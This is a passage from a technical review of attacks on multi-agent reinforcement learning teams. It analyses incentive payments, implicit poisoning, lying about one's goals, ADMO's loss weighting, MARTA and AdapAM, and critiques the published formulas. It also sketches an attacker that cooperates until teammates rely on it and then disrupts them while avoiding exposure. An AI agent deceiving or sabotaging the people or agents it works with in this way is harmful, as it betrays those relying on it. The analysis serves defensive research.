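$$\mathbb E\left[b_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]=\mathbb E\left[b_t\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\right]=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The payment contributes nothing, but the rest of the gradient is still there. The rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma from the background section gives the same answer. Agent 2's probability of cooperating moves in proportion to $\eta_C-\eta_D-1$, and if both payments are 50, this is −1, exactly what it would be with no payments at all.

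What the payment does add is noise. Take a single round in which Agent 1 defects and Agent 2 picks either action with probability 0.5. Suppose Agent 2's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of defecting. The update is then half the reward after a defection and minus half the reward after a cooperation:

| | Update after defecting | Update after cooperating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
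| Payment of 50 | 24 | −23.5 | 0.25 |

The average update is the same, but the spread around it is 19 times as large, so Agent 2 would need about 361 times as many rounds to estimate the direction equally well. Individual updates are very large rather than close to zero, and each one reinforces whatever the agent has just done, so an agent could become fixed on an action it happened to try early. Yang and colleagues' learners have no protection against this in these two games because they use the plain formula without a baseline. Subtracting the average return for each round would remove nearly all the extra noise.

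In Escape Room, by contrast, an exit ends the episode before its five steps are up and so cuts off the payments. Suppose the attacker in ER(2,1) pays 50 per step and would go along with any plan for getting out. With Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the receiver's options are worth the following:

| What the receiver does | Payments | Environment reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at step 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
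| Pulls the lever at step 1 so that the attacker can leave | 50 | −1 | 49 |
| Stays put for all five steps | 245.05 | 0 | 245.05 |
| Stays put until step 5, then leaves | 245.05 | 9.61 | 254.66 |

Staying is worth about four times as much as leaving at once. The expected gradient is far from zero and pushes the receiver towards staying in the room. Waiting until the last step would be slightly better still, but it would be hard to learn because Yang and colleagues' agents observe where everyone stands and how much they have paid out, but not the step number.

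The same incentive applies to every teammate in a larger team, since any exit ends the payments for everyone. An honest LIO agent can offer a teammate at most 2 for pulling the lever, while that teammate would lose up to 195 from an early exit. The spare robot in ER(4,2) doesn't help if no robot has an incentive to end the episode.

The measured results fit this account better than the original one. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the team had some successes during the first 1,800 episodes, while the agents were exploring, and then very few. If the payments had stopped the receivers' policies from changing, the early success rate should have roughly persisted. Two robots that choose at random among the lever, the start and the door have a 2 in 9 chance of getting out at each step, or 72% over five steps. A fall to near zero suggests that the policies did change. It doesn't prove this,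 because a new network may already favour one position, and exploration would hide that preference until the agents explored less.

The two accounts also lead to different defences. Both PIMbot papers suggest making agents explore independently of the payments they receive. That would help an agent whose learning had stalled. It would not help one that has correctly learned that staying pays more. Li and colleagues also suggest caps and sanity checks on incoming payments, which look more promising here. Never leaving beats leaving at once only when the constant payment exceeds

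$$\frac{10}{0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+0.99^4}\approx 2.56.$$

If the receiver capped payments at LIO's usual maximum of 2, staying would be worth 9.80 and leaving at once 12, so staying would no longer be the better choice, though the payment might still delay the exit. In a team of four, the cap would have to apply to the sum of all payments, because three teammates paying 2 each would together exceed the threshold.

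### Steering a learner through behaviour alone

PIMbot's attacker picks its behaviour from a short list. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem for a team of two. The attacker controls one agent throughout training and wants the other, the victim, to learn a target policy. It cannot tamper with the victim's rewards or observations, so it can only replace its own agent's default policy $\pi_1^0$ with another policy $\pi_1$. The victim then learns a best response to $\pi_1$.

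The attacker looks for the $\pi_1$ that stays closest to the default while making the target policy better for the victim than any alternative by a margin $\epsilon$. (Only the states that the pair actually visits count.) In the simplest version, the cost is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)=\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\left|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_1^0(a\mid s)\right|.$$

Unlike the interceptor's formula, this one gives a participant attacker a meaningful penalty for departing from its default behaviour, which could expose it.

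Suppose that in a two-agent Stag Hunt, a failed stag hunt yields no reward, the attacker's agent hunts the stag by default, and the attacker wants the victim to hunt hares. The attacker has to lower its agent's probability of hunting the stag from 1 to just under 0.2, where hares become the better choice for the victim. The attack cost is slightly more than 1.6 out of a possible 2.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the attacker's choice of action cannot make the victim cooperate, because defecting earns the victim 1 more whatever the attacker does. Paying the victim more than 1 for cooperating would make cooperation the better choice. The attacker's actions have more influence in repeated play, since the attacker can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

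Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in general it is NP-hard even to decide whether a suitable $\pi_1$ exists. By contrast, an attacker that can set the victim's rewards without limit can always impose its target policy. Choosing $\pi_1$ is hard because the attacker's behaviour changes both the rewards the victim gets in each state and how often the victim visits each state, and these effects multiply. If the attacker's actions affect only the rewards, and the pair keeps visiting every state under the target policy, the problem can be solved efficiently.

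They also give a lower limit on the cost of any successful attack:

$$\mathrm{Cost}\ge\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\chi_0\rVert_\infty}{\lVert R_2\rVert_\infty+\gamma\lVert V\rVert_\infty}.$$

Here $\chi_0$ measures how much the victim would gain by departing from the target policy in one state while the attacker's agent follows its default policy, $R_2$ is the victim's reward function, and $V$ is the value of the target policy against that default. The attack's cost may be low if the target policy is already nearly as good as the alternatives. In the single-round Stag Hunt, where $\gamma$ is 0, the largest gain is 4 and the largest reward is 5, so the limit is 0.4, well below the true cost of 1.6.

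Because finding an exact solution is infeasible in general, Mohammadi and colleagues search for a good one in small steps. Their first algorithm holds the victim's pattern of visits fixed, improves the attacker's policy slightly, and then recalculates the visits. In one test, the victim manages a warehouse and decides how many items to buy, while the attacker controls customer demand, which is random by default. The attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items. In a second test, the attacker wants the victim to always move right, although the attacker's agent moves left by default and the victim does better when both move in the same direction.

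The search found attacks with a lower cost than those found by versions that ignored the cost or took large steps. The attack became harder when the attacker's policy controlled its agent only part of the time. It also became harder when the victim accepted a less than optimal policy, because the target then needed a wider margin.

For continuous environments, they alternately trained neural networks for the attacker and a simulated victim, giving the victim five times as many episodes per round. The victim's reward depended on its distance from a goal, and the attacker was trained to make it stop short. When training put enough weight on the attack's success, the trained attackers brought the victim closer to the target behaviour than random or hand-written attackers did.

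These results cover only one victim. With several victims, the attacker would have to work out which equilibrium they would reach, although Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that it might also be able to exploit conflicts between the victims' goals.

### Lying about one's own goals

An attacker can also influence a victim through what it claims to want. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study two-player games in which the victim knows its own rewards but has only the attacker's word, or some other unreliable source, for the attacker's. The attacker chooses which false reward function to spread and then which policy to play against a victim that believes it. In their example, the victim chooses U or D and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell gives the victim's reward first:

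| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim plays D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

L is never worse for the attacker than R. A victim that knows this expects L and plays D, so the attacker gets 0. If the attacker instead spreads the claim that it prefers R, the victim expects R and plays U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5, its best possible reward.

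This plan works only if the attacker both lies and plays L. If it plays L without having lied, the victim plays D and the attacker gets 0. If it lies and then plays R, consistent with the lie, it also gets 0.

This resembles a combined attack, but the lie changes the victim's belief about the attacker. The victim still receives its true rewards, so the lie isn't reward manipulation as defined for interceptors and paying teammates.

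Searching over all possible lies would be difficult, so McMahan and colleagues restrict the search to false reward functions under which one course of action is clearly best for the attacker, whatever the victim does. Any victim that assumes its opponent is rational will then expect that course of action, so choosing a lie amounts to choosing a fake policy. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game. For each of the attacker's actions in each state, it works out how the victim would respond if it expected that action, then uses a linear program to find the real behaviour that gives the attacker the most reward against that response. If the victim has several equally good responses, the algorithm assumes the one that is worst for the attacker. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

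The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards and how the victim forms its beliefs. A suspicious victim can ignore the claim and protect itself against the worst case. In the example, it would choose U and D with equal probability, which guarantees it an average of 0.5. The attacker would still average 2.5 by playing L, because it knows the victim's rewards and can predict this caution. The paper is theoretical, and its victims plan from their beliefs instead of learning by trial and error. A victim that learned over repeated rounds would see the attacker keep choosing L and switch to D.

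## Modelling the choice between self-interest and disruption

An attacker may want to profit, to do damage, or both. The simplest way to model this is to give the attacker a fixed reward function. In Liu and Lai's experiment with can-collecting robots, the attacker either maximised the first robot's reward or minimised the rewards of the other two. Both goals are weighted sums of the three robots' rewards, with weights of 1, 0 and 0 for profit and 0, −1 and −1 for damage. Other weights would mix the two goals. The attack would work the same way with any weights, because it only needs a target policy that scores well under the chosen function.

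The 2026 PIMbot paper has a more ambitious aim, which is an attacker that adjusts the mixture while it attacks.

### The margin objective

Li and colleagues measure the attacker's profit by how far its return exceeds the average return of its teammates:

$$M=R_a-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq a}R_j .$$

Here $R_a$ is the attacker's return, $R_j$ is teammate $j$'s return, and $N$ is the number of agents. An attacker that maximises $M$ has a margin objective.

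An attacker with a margin objective maximises the difference between its own reward and its teammates' average, so it also gains when its teammates lose. Suppose it can have 10 while its teammates average 9, or 2 while they average −5. A selfish attacker would take the 10, but one with a margin objective takes the 2 because the margin is 7 instead of 1, giving up 8 of its own reward to lower its teammates' average by 14.

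The table applies the margin objective to one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and one step of ER(2,1). Team welfare is the sum of the two rewards.

| Outcome | Attacker | Teammate | Margin | Team welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Only the attacker defects | 0 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Attacker leaves, teammate pulls the lever | 10 | −1 | 11 | 9 |
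| Attacker pulls the lever, teammate leaves | −1 | 10 | −11 | 9 |
| Attacker stays put, teammate pulls the lever | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises the attacker's own reward by 1 but its margin by 3, so the margin objective strengthens the temptation to defect. This objective also makes the attacker indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, although the team loses 2 more under mutual defection. In Escape Room, the outcome with the highest margin also has the highest team welfare, so a large margin does not necessarily mean that the attacker has damaged the team.

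In a zero-sum game these distinctions disappear, because the attacker's gain is the victim's loss. In other games, an attacker that only maximises its own reward may leave the victim unharmed. Wenbo Guo and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* by training the attacker to raise its own expected reward and lower the victim's at the same time. With two players, the margin objective is the difference between those rewards. Their attacker manipulated only its own actions, and the victim had already finished training.

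Psychologists use a continuous scale for such preferences, called social value orientation. It describes how a person weighs their own payoff against someone else's by an angle $\varphi$:

$$U=\cos\varphi\; R_{\text{own}}+\sin\varphi\; R_{\text{other}} .$$

At 45° the person values both payoffs equally. At 0° they care only about their own payoff, which represents self-interest. At −45° they maximise their own payoff minus the other person's, as in the margin objective. At −90° they care only about reducing the other person's payoff, which represents disruption.

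### ADMO's two losses

ADMO (adaptive multi-objective optimisation) combines the margin objective with a goal for team welfare. Li and colleagues introduce it because the four tactics from the earlier PIMbot experiments are separate rules, which gradient descent cannot blend. ADMO replaces them with two loss functions that the attacker tries to minimise.

The incentive loss is the negative of the expected margin plus a charge for payments:

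$$L_{\text{inc}}=-\mathbb E[M]+\beta_b\,C(\eta^a).$$

$C$ is LIO's measure of how much reward the attacker gives out, $\eta^a$ denotes the parameters of the attacker's incentive function, and $\beta_b$ sets the size of the penalty.

The policy loss concerns team welfare $W$, the sum of all agents' returns:

$$L_{\text{pol}}=-s\,\mathbb E[W]+\frac{\lambda_d}{2}\left\lVert\theta^a-\theta^{\text{ref}}\right\rVert^2 .$$

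The mode $s$ is either +1 or −1. The attacker lowers its loss by raising team welfare when $s=+1$ and by reducing it when $s=-1$. The other term in the loss penalises drift, the distance between the attacker's policy parameters $\theta^a$ and an earlier copy of them. Li and colleagues use this distance as an easily computed substitute for the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The substitute treats all parameters alike, although changing one weight may affect behaviour far more than changing another.

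The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\alpha_1L_{\text{inc}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{pol}},\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1,\qquad \alpha_1\ge c_1,\;\alpha_2\ge c_2 .$$

The floors $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent either weight from falling too low. Both start at 0.1.

The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ balance two goals, increasing the attacker's margin and reducing team welfare, and the attacker may use either lever for each goal. Li and colleagues describe ADMO as balancing the two levers, and the names of the losses suggest that $\alpha_1$ controls the reward lever and $\alpha_2$ the action lever. But each loss depends on both the attacker's actions and its payments. For example, the attacker can increase its margin by walking through the door and reduce team welfare by changing what it pays.

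The formulas also discourage the attacker from using the reward lever. An agent's return includes the payments it receives but doesn't subtract the payments it makes. In a team of two, a payment of 1 therefore lowers the attacker's margin by 1 and raises team welfare by 1. With $s=-1$, both effects count against the attacker, so gradient descent pushes its payments towards zero. Paying could be worthwhile only through its effect on what the teammate learns. LIO's update calculates that effect explicitly, but Li and colleagues don't say whether ADMO's gradients include it. If they don't, the attacker would gradually stop paying and would manipulate only actions.

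ADMO also assumes that the attacker knows its teammates' returns, including the rewards they give one another. The attacker needs this information to estimate its margin and the team's welfare.

### How the weights change the attacker's goal

With two agents, the margin is $R_a-R_j$ and team welfare is $R_a+R_j$. Leaving aside the charge for payments and the drift penalty, an attacker with $s=+1$ maximises

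$$(1-\alpha_2)(R_a-R_j)+\alpha_2(R_a+R_j)=R_a-(1-2\alpha_2)R_j .$$

With $s=-1$, it maximises

$$(1-\alpha_2)(R_a-R_j)-\alpha_2(R_a+R_j)=(1-2\alpha_2)R_a-R_j .$$

The table gives the resulting goals for three values of $\alpha_2$. The top and bottom rows are the extremes that floors of 0.1 allow.

| Weight on team welfare, $\alpha_2$ | Goal with $s=+1$ | Goal with $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $R_a-0.8R_j$ | $0.8R_a-R_j$ |
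| 0.5 | $R_a$ | $-R_j$ |
| 0.9 | $R_a+0.8R_j$ | $-0.8R_a-R_j$ |

With $s=+1$, the attacker always tries to raise its own return, and the weights determine whether it also tries to hurt or help the teammate. When the weights are equal, it is purely selfish. With $s=-1$, it always tries to lower the teammate's return, and the weights determine how it treats its own. When $\alpha_2$ is above 0.5, it tries to lower its own return too, like the PIMbot attacker that reversed its policy updates.

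In Escape Room with $s=-1$, the attacker's choice can depend on the weight $\alpha_2$. Suppose the teammate is pulling the lever in ER(2,1), and the attacker can leave or stay put. Staying put scores 1 whatever the weight. Leaving scores 9 when $\alpha_2$ is 0.1, 1 when it is 0.5 and −7 when it is 0.9. The attacker therefore leaves if $\alpha_2$ is below 0.5 and blocks the task by staying put if it is above 0.5.

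The two modes share only one goal, the margin objective at $\alpha_2=0$, which the floors exclude. Turning a purely selfish attacker into a purely disruptive one therefore requires changing $s$, not just the weights.

With $s=+1$ and $N$ agents, the attacker is purely selfish at $\alpha_2=1/N$. This value falls as the team grows because $M$ uses the average of the teammates' returns and $W$ uses their sum. In a team of four, the attacker helps its teammates when $\alpha_2$, the weight on team welfare, exceeds 0.25.

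### The minimum-norm rule

At each update, ADMO calculates one gradient for each loss and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) credits this multi-objective optimisation method to Désidéri, who published it in 2012 as a way to find a direction that improves several objectives at once. Li and colleagues take their formula from Lin and colleagues' work on recommendations for online shoppers. According to *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lin and colleagues built on Désidéri's method to increase both sales and clicks.

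If two gradients are drawn as arrows from the same point, their weighted averages lie on the line between the tips. The rule picks the point on that line closest to the arrows' starting point. Unless that point is one of the tips, the resulting step is perpendicular to the line, so it improves both objectives by the same amount.

The examples below leave out the floors and give each gradient as a direction of improvement, which is the loss gradient with its sign reversed. The last column gives the improvement in each objective per unit of learning rate.

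| Directions of improvement | Weights | Combined step | Improvement in each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.80, 0.20 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2) | 0.505, 0.495 | (0.01, 0.10) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the shorter one gets four times the weight of the longer one. The weights depend on the size of the gradients, not on how much the attacker cares about each goal, so multiplying all of one goal's rewards by ten would change the weights.

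The other two rows show that the step shrinks as the goals come into conflict. An attacker choosing between self-interest and disruption would have to commit to one when it could not have both. The minimum-norm rule instead searches for a compromise and stops if there is none.

A point is Pareto-stationary if no small step can improve both objectives. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* explains that Désidéri's method reaches such a point with a suitable learning rate. Li and colleagues likewise say that ADMO yields Pareto-stationary updates, but this reveals little about how the attacker will behave. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from defection to cooperation changes the attacker's margin by −3 and team welfare by +1. With $s=+1$, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 cancel these effects. Every policy is then Pareto-stationary, so an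 attacker that can only choose its own action keeps whatever policy it starts with. With $s=-1$, defection serves both goals and the attacker learns to defect.

The rule has a clearer meaning when the attacker's policy has more than one parameter. Let $x$ be the direction that raises the attacker's own return fastest, and $y$ the direction that raises its only teammate's return fastest. If the floors do not affect the weights and both weights are positive, the combined steps are

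$$s=+1:\; x-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}\,y,\qquad\qquad s=-1:\; -\left(y-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x\right).$$

This calculation, which is not in Li and colleagues' paper, again leaves out the payment charge and the drift penalty. The attacker raises its own return without changing the teammate's when $s=+1$, and lowers the teammate's return without changing its own when $s=-1$. For example, if $x=(1,0)$ and $y=(0.5,1)$, the step with $s=-1$ is $(0,-1)$, which lowers the teammate's return by 1 and leaves the attacker's unchanged.

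In a team of four with $s=-1$, the attacker gains exactly as much as its average teammate loses. ADMO then never has to sacrifice its own return to cause damage, and it searches for damage that leaves its return unchanged or increases it.

### Floors, a missing step and the optimiser

The floors can undo the guarantee that both objectives improve. Suppose the directions of improvement are (1, 0) and (−20, 0). Without floors, weights of about 0.95 and 0.05 cancel them. A floor of 0.1 raises the smaller weight to 0.1, and the combined step becomes

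$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$$

in the first coordinate. The objective with the small gradient now gets worse, while the other improves by 22. With floors of 0.1, this happens whenever two opposing gradients differ in length by a factor of more than nine. In that case the floors decide in favour of the larger gradient.

The formula that Li and colleagues print for the weights also appears to be incomplete. It calculates how far each weight should be above its floor, but ignores the requirement that this amount must not be negative. The next steps should be to correct any negative amounts and add the floors back, but Li and colleagues print neither step and put the result of the formula straight into the update. The *PE-LTR* demonstration code by jackielinxiao (2019) for Lin and colleagues' algorithm includes the correction for the simple case in which the floors are zero. Another implementation,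 also called *PE-LTR*, has non-zero floors and includes both steps.

The omission changes the attacker's step. For gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) with floors of 0.1, the printed formula gives weights of 0.7 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1, and the step is (0.7, 0.2) instead of (0.8, 0.4). For (1, 0) and (−20, 0), it gives weights of about 0.85 and −0.05, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction, with a step of (1.9, 0) instead of (−1.1, 0). The program may still include the steps missing from the paper.

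ADMO then passes the combined gradient to AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate by its recent size. The rescaling can also undo the compromise. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), the minimum-norm step is about (0.01, 0.10). On its first update, AdamW would scale both coordinates to the same size, giving a step in the direction (1, 1). This improves one objective by 1 and worsens the other by 0.8. It also makes the step large even though the objectives conflict strongly. On later updates, the effect depends on earlier gradients.

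### Whether ADMO switches in real time

Li and colleagues claim that ADMO switches in real time between maximising the attacker's own reward and disrupting the team, depending on the behaviour it observes. Before training, their algorithm sets $s$ to +1 or −1 and both floors to 0.1. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play, and the attacker estimates its own return, its teammates' average return, team welfare and the success rate.
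2. The attacker updates moving averages of the success rate and of a variance, apparently that of the payments.
3. It calculates the two losses and their gradients, updates the floors and solves for the weights.
4. It changes its policy and incentive function using the combined gradient, or skips the update if that gradient is zero.
5. At regular intervals, it replaces the reference policy with its current policy and checks for drift.
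6. If it has exceeded its payment budget, it pays nothing until the next episode.

None of these steps changes $s$. The weights adapt, but the attacker tries either to raise team welfare throughout training or to lower it throughout. The algorithm therefore does not do what Li and colleagues claim. It can change the weight the attacker gives to its own return when $s=-1$, and the weight it gives to its teammates when $s=+1$. The paper does not describe a rule for changing the mode, though the released code might contain one.

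The paper also gives no formula for updating the floors, which are the main way the observed success rate could influence the attack. Li and colleagues imply that $c_1$ should rise when the payments vary a lot, and $c_2$ when progress stalls. They don't say how quickly, or what keeps the sum of the floors below 1. If the sum reached 1, the floors would determine the weights completely and the minimum-norm rule would have no effect.

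Their remark about the mode contradicts the loss function. They write that the controller favours adversarial pressure when $s=+1$ and $c_2$ is large. But with $s=+1$, the policy loss falls as team welfare rises, so a larger $c_2$, which puts more weight on that loss, makes the attacker more helpful. If the sign in the loss were reversed, the remark would make sense for $s=+1$, but $s=-1$ would then be the helpful mode. Reproducing the attack requires knowing which version of the loss the experiments used.

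Another problem is that the drift condition can never hold. The algorithm is meant to set $\lambda_d$ temporarily to 0.05 if the drift exceeds 0.5, but it checks this immediately after copying the current policy into the reference policy, when the drift is zero. Checking before the copy would fix this.

The payment budget works as described, but it can interrupt the attacker's influence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payments stop once the budget runs out, and the remaining rounds of the episode push the teammate back towards defection.

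Li and colleagues write that the attacker in their Stag Hunt experiment changes its environment reward to penalise cooperation, but neither loss contains such a change. The experiment may have used a different objective from the one in the equations, which makes it harder to attribute the results to ADMO's weighting.

### Attackers that choose when and whom to attack

Other models let the attacker switch during an attack, but only the timing or the victim changes. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such an attacker to train agents to carry on when a teammate malfunctions. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners to the team's training. At each step, the Switcher either does nothing or selects one agent to malfunction. The Adversary then replaces that agent's action with either a random one or the most harmful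 one.

The Switcher maximises

$$-\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R_t+c\,\mathbb 1(\text{an agent malfunctions at step }t)\right)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $c$ is the cost of a malfunction. It causes a fault only where it expects the damage to exceed the cost. If a fault at a road junction would cost the team 5 and a fault elsewhere 0.5, a Switcher with $c=1$ would act only at the junction. In a simulated traffic task, the Switcher did concentrate its faults at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave.

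When $c$ is close to zero, the Switcher can cause faults everywhere with little penalty, and the team may learn to be too cautious. Mguni and colleagues also study a version that replaces $c$ with a fixed budget of faults. They prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a unique value, and that a form of Q-learning finds it when the learners use tables or linear functions. The proofs do not cover deep networks, but in experiments with them, MARTA improved the team's final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft, 44.6% in a foraging game and 21.4% in a game of tag.

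MARTA's attacker manipulates only actions and always aims to reduce the team's reward. The cost $c$ applies to every step with a malfunction, so continuing a fault incurs the same cost as starting one.

AdapAM, an attack on trained teams, makes a more detailed choice at each step, selecting a victim and the action to try to induce. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this choice between two networks to make it easier to learn. One picks the victim, and the other picks an action for that victim. With ten agents and ten actions each, the attacker then chooses from ten options twice instead of from a hundred combinations at once.

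AdapAM brings about the chosen action by altering the victim's observation, not by manipulating the action directly. The attacker cannot see inside the victims' networks, so it trains copies that imitate their behaviour and uses them to work out how to alter the observation. In eight environments, Chen and colleagues found that AdapAM generally did more damage than four other attacks, and that its changes to the observations were the smallest and the hardest to detect. The attacker's reward is always the negative of the team's reward.

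| Model | What the attacker adjusts during the attack | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai's combined attack | When to interfere, depending on the agents' choices | Reward function |
| ADMO | Weights on margin and team welfare | Whether it raises or lowers team welfare |
| MARTA | When to cause a fault and in which agent | Goal of lowering the team's reward |
| AdapAM | Which agent to mislead and into which action | Goal of lowering the team's reward |

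### What a model of switching would need

A model in which the attacker really switches between self-interest and disruption needs a record of its current mode, a trigger for changing it and a cost for doing so. If $z_t$ is the mode at step $t$, the attacker's reward could be

$$u_{z_t}(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\kappa\,\mathbb 1(z_t\neq z_{t-1}).$$

Here $u_{\text{self}}$ could be the attacker's own reward, $u_{\text{disrupt}}$ the negative of the team's total reward, and $\kappa$ the cost of switching. Unlike MARTA's cost, $\kappa$ applies only when the mode changes.

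The state has to include the mode because the penalty for the next choice depends on it. It should also include whatever evidence the attacker uses to decide. ADMO already tracks the team's success rate, so a simple trigger could set $s=-1$ when that rate rises above 80% and $s=+1$ when it falls below 30%. The attacker would help the team until the others relied on it, then disrupt them. The gap between the thresholds would stop small fluctuations from changing the mode every few episodes.

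A switching cost has the same effect if the attacker learns when to switch. Suppose that disruption is currently worth 2 more per episode than self-interest and that the switching cost $\kappa$ is 20. Switching is worthwhile only if the attacker expects this advantage to last more than ten episodes. The switching cost could represent the risk that a sudden change of behaviour exposes the attacker, or the time its teammates take to adapt.

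A learned trigger raises a harder problem, because the attacker needs a common scale for comparing its two goals. If it picks the mode with the higher reward, the result depends on the units. Multiplying the disruption reward by ten would make the attacker more disruptive even though nothing in the game had changed. One solution is to give the attacker a fixed overall goal, such as causing the most total damage before anyone detects it, and to treat the modes as strategies for achieving that goal. The other is to let an outside event set the mode, such as an order from whoever controls the robot, so that the attacker does not have to learn which mode to choose.

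If the attacker's overall goal is fixed and the victims have finished learning, McMahan and colleagues' method for finding an optimal attack applies, with the attacker's mode added to the state. If the victims are still learning, the attacker also has to predict how each change of mode will affect what they learn. Cooperating early may make the victims easier to exploit later, but it also gives them time to learn to complete the task without the attacker's help.

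## What the experiments show about the combined attack

Li and colleagues tested ADMO, their adaptive attacker, on two kinds of team. LIO agents reward one another for cooperating, while Reciprocators reward themselves for returning help and harm. The tests covered Escape Room, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, with 10 runs per environment. ADMO has one mode for raising team welfare and another for lowering it, but Li and colleagues do not state which mode each test used.

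### Results against LIO agents and Reciprocators

| Victims | Game | Without ADMO | With ADMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | Escape Room | Not given as a number | The attacker's reward and success rate rise |
| LIO | Prisoner's Dilemma | Not given as a number | Almost no change |
| LIO | Stag Hunt, 2, 3 and 4 agents | Success rises gradually | Success falls towards zero |
| Reciprocators | ER(4,3) | 80–90% success | Near zero |
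| Reciprocators | ER(4,2) | 80–90% success | Below 30% |
| Reciprocators | Prisoner's Dilemma, 2, 3 and 4 agents | About 90% success | Below 10% |
| Reciprocators | Stag Hunt, 2, 3 and 4 agents | 80–90% success | Near zero |

In Escape Room against LIO, the attacker earned noticeably more than its teammates, whose rewards fell or varied more. Episodes also became slightly longer in some configurations. The unequal rewards don't mean that the team failed, because rewards are also unequal in the best outcome of Escape Room.

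The Stag Hunt tests against LIO ran for 5,000 episodes, and Li and colleagues averaged the results over 10 trials with different random seeds. The agents gradually learned to hunt the stag together when there was no attacker, but when there was one, their success kept falling as training went on, in all three team sizes.

For the Reciprocator tests, Li and colleagues added their attacker to Zhou and colleagues' software and used the same network designs and training settings. Escape Room, Stag Hunt and the larger teams were new tests for Reciprocators. Li and colleagues give payoffs for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma but not for the three- and four-player versions.

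In a test of computing overhead on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, ADMO caused higher and more frequent spikes in processor use and slightly higher temperatures, but did not overload the device for any sustained period.

### What "success" measures

In the Escape Room tests against LIO, Li and colleagues report success separately for each agent and treat a rise in the attacker's success as a sign that the attack works. In the Reciprocator tests, they look for a fall in the team's success instead. Because the first measures the attacker's gain and the second measures damage to the team, the two sets of results cannot be combined into one finding about how harmful ADMO is.

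Li and colleagues do not define success for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which could be the share of rounds in which everyone cooperates or a rescaled reward. The choice matters because the same attack has almost no effect on LIO agents and a very large effect on Reciprocators. They also describe all agents' rewards in the LIO test as near zero. The two players' environment rewards always add up to −2, −3 or −4 per round, so both can be near zero only if the plotted rewards include payments or the scale of the plot makes −1 look small.

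In Stag Hunt, success is the environment reward divided by 5, the payoff for catching a stag. Agents that all hunt hares receive 1 each and should therefore score 0.2. A score near zero has at least two explanations. Li and colleagues write that the score derives "primarily" from stag captures, so their program may leave hares out. Alternatively, the honest agents may have kept hunting the stag without the attacker and caught nothing. The second would be much more interesting, because an agent that learns from its own environment reward should give up on the stag and switch to hares. Something would have to keep it hunting the stag, and payments could do that. The released code should show which is right.

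### Whether the attacker had a reward lever

Zhou and colleagues designed Reciprocators without a way to give one another rewards directly, and criticise LIO and similar methods for needing extra actions that change other agents' rewards. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe Reciprocators as having a "reward-sharing" mechanism that ADMO can disrupt.

The researchers may have added a payment channel to Zhou and colleagues' software. If so, the victims were a hybrid of the two methods, and their vulnerability could come from the added channel. If not, the attacker could influence its teammates only through its actions, and the largest effects in the table are evidence only about manipulating actions.

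In the Prisoner's Dilemma, actions alone would probably be enough to stop cooperation. Zhou and colleagues found that Reciprocators resist exploitation. One of their test opponents was MFOS, a method that learns over many training runs how to steer another agent's learning. Against an ordinary learner, MFOS averaged a reward of −0.65 and the learner −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS averaged −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06. But MFOS maximises its own reward, so it can gain from cooperating when exploitation fails. An attacker that only needs to stop cooperation can defect in every round, regardless of its own reward.

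A Reciprocator has no effective response to an agent that always defects. It measures another agent's influence against that agent's average behaviour, so the measured influence of a completely predictable agent shrinks to zero. Zhou and colleagues saw this happen with an ordinary learner that had settled into cooperating. The Reciprocator went back to following the game's own rewards and defected. Against a constant defector, following those rewards and punishing the defector both lead to mutual defection.

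### Whether two levers did more than one

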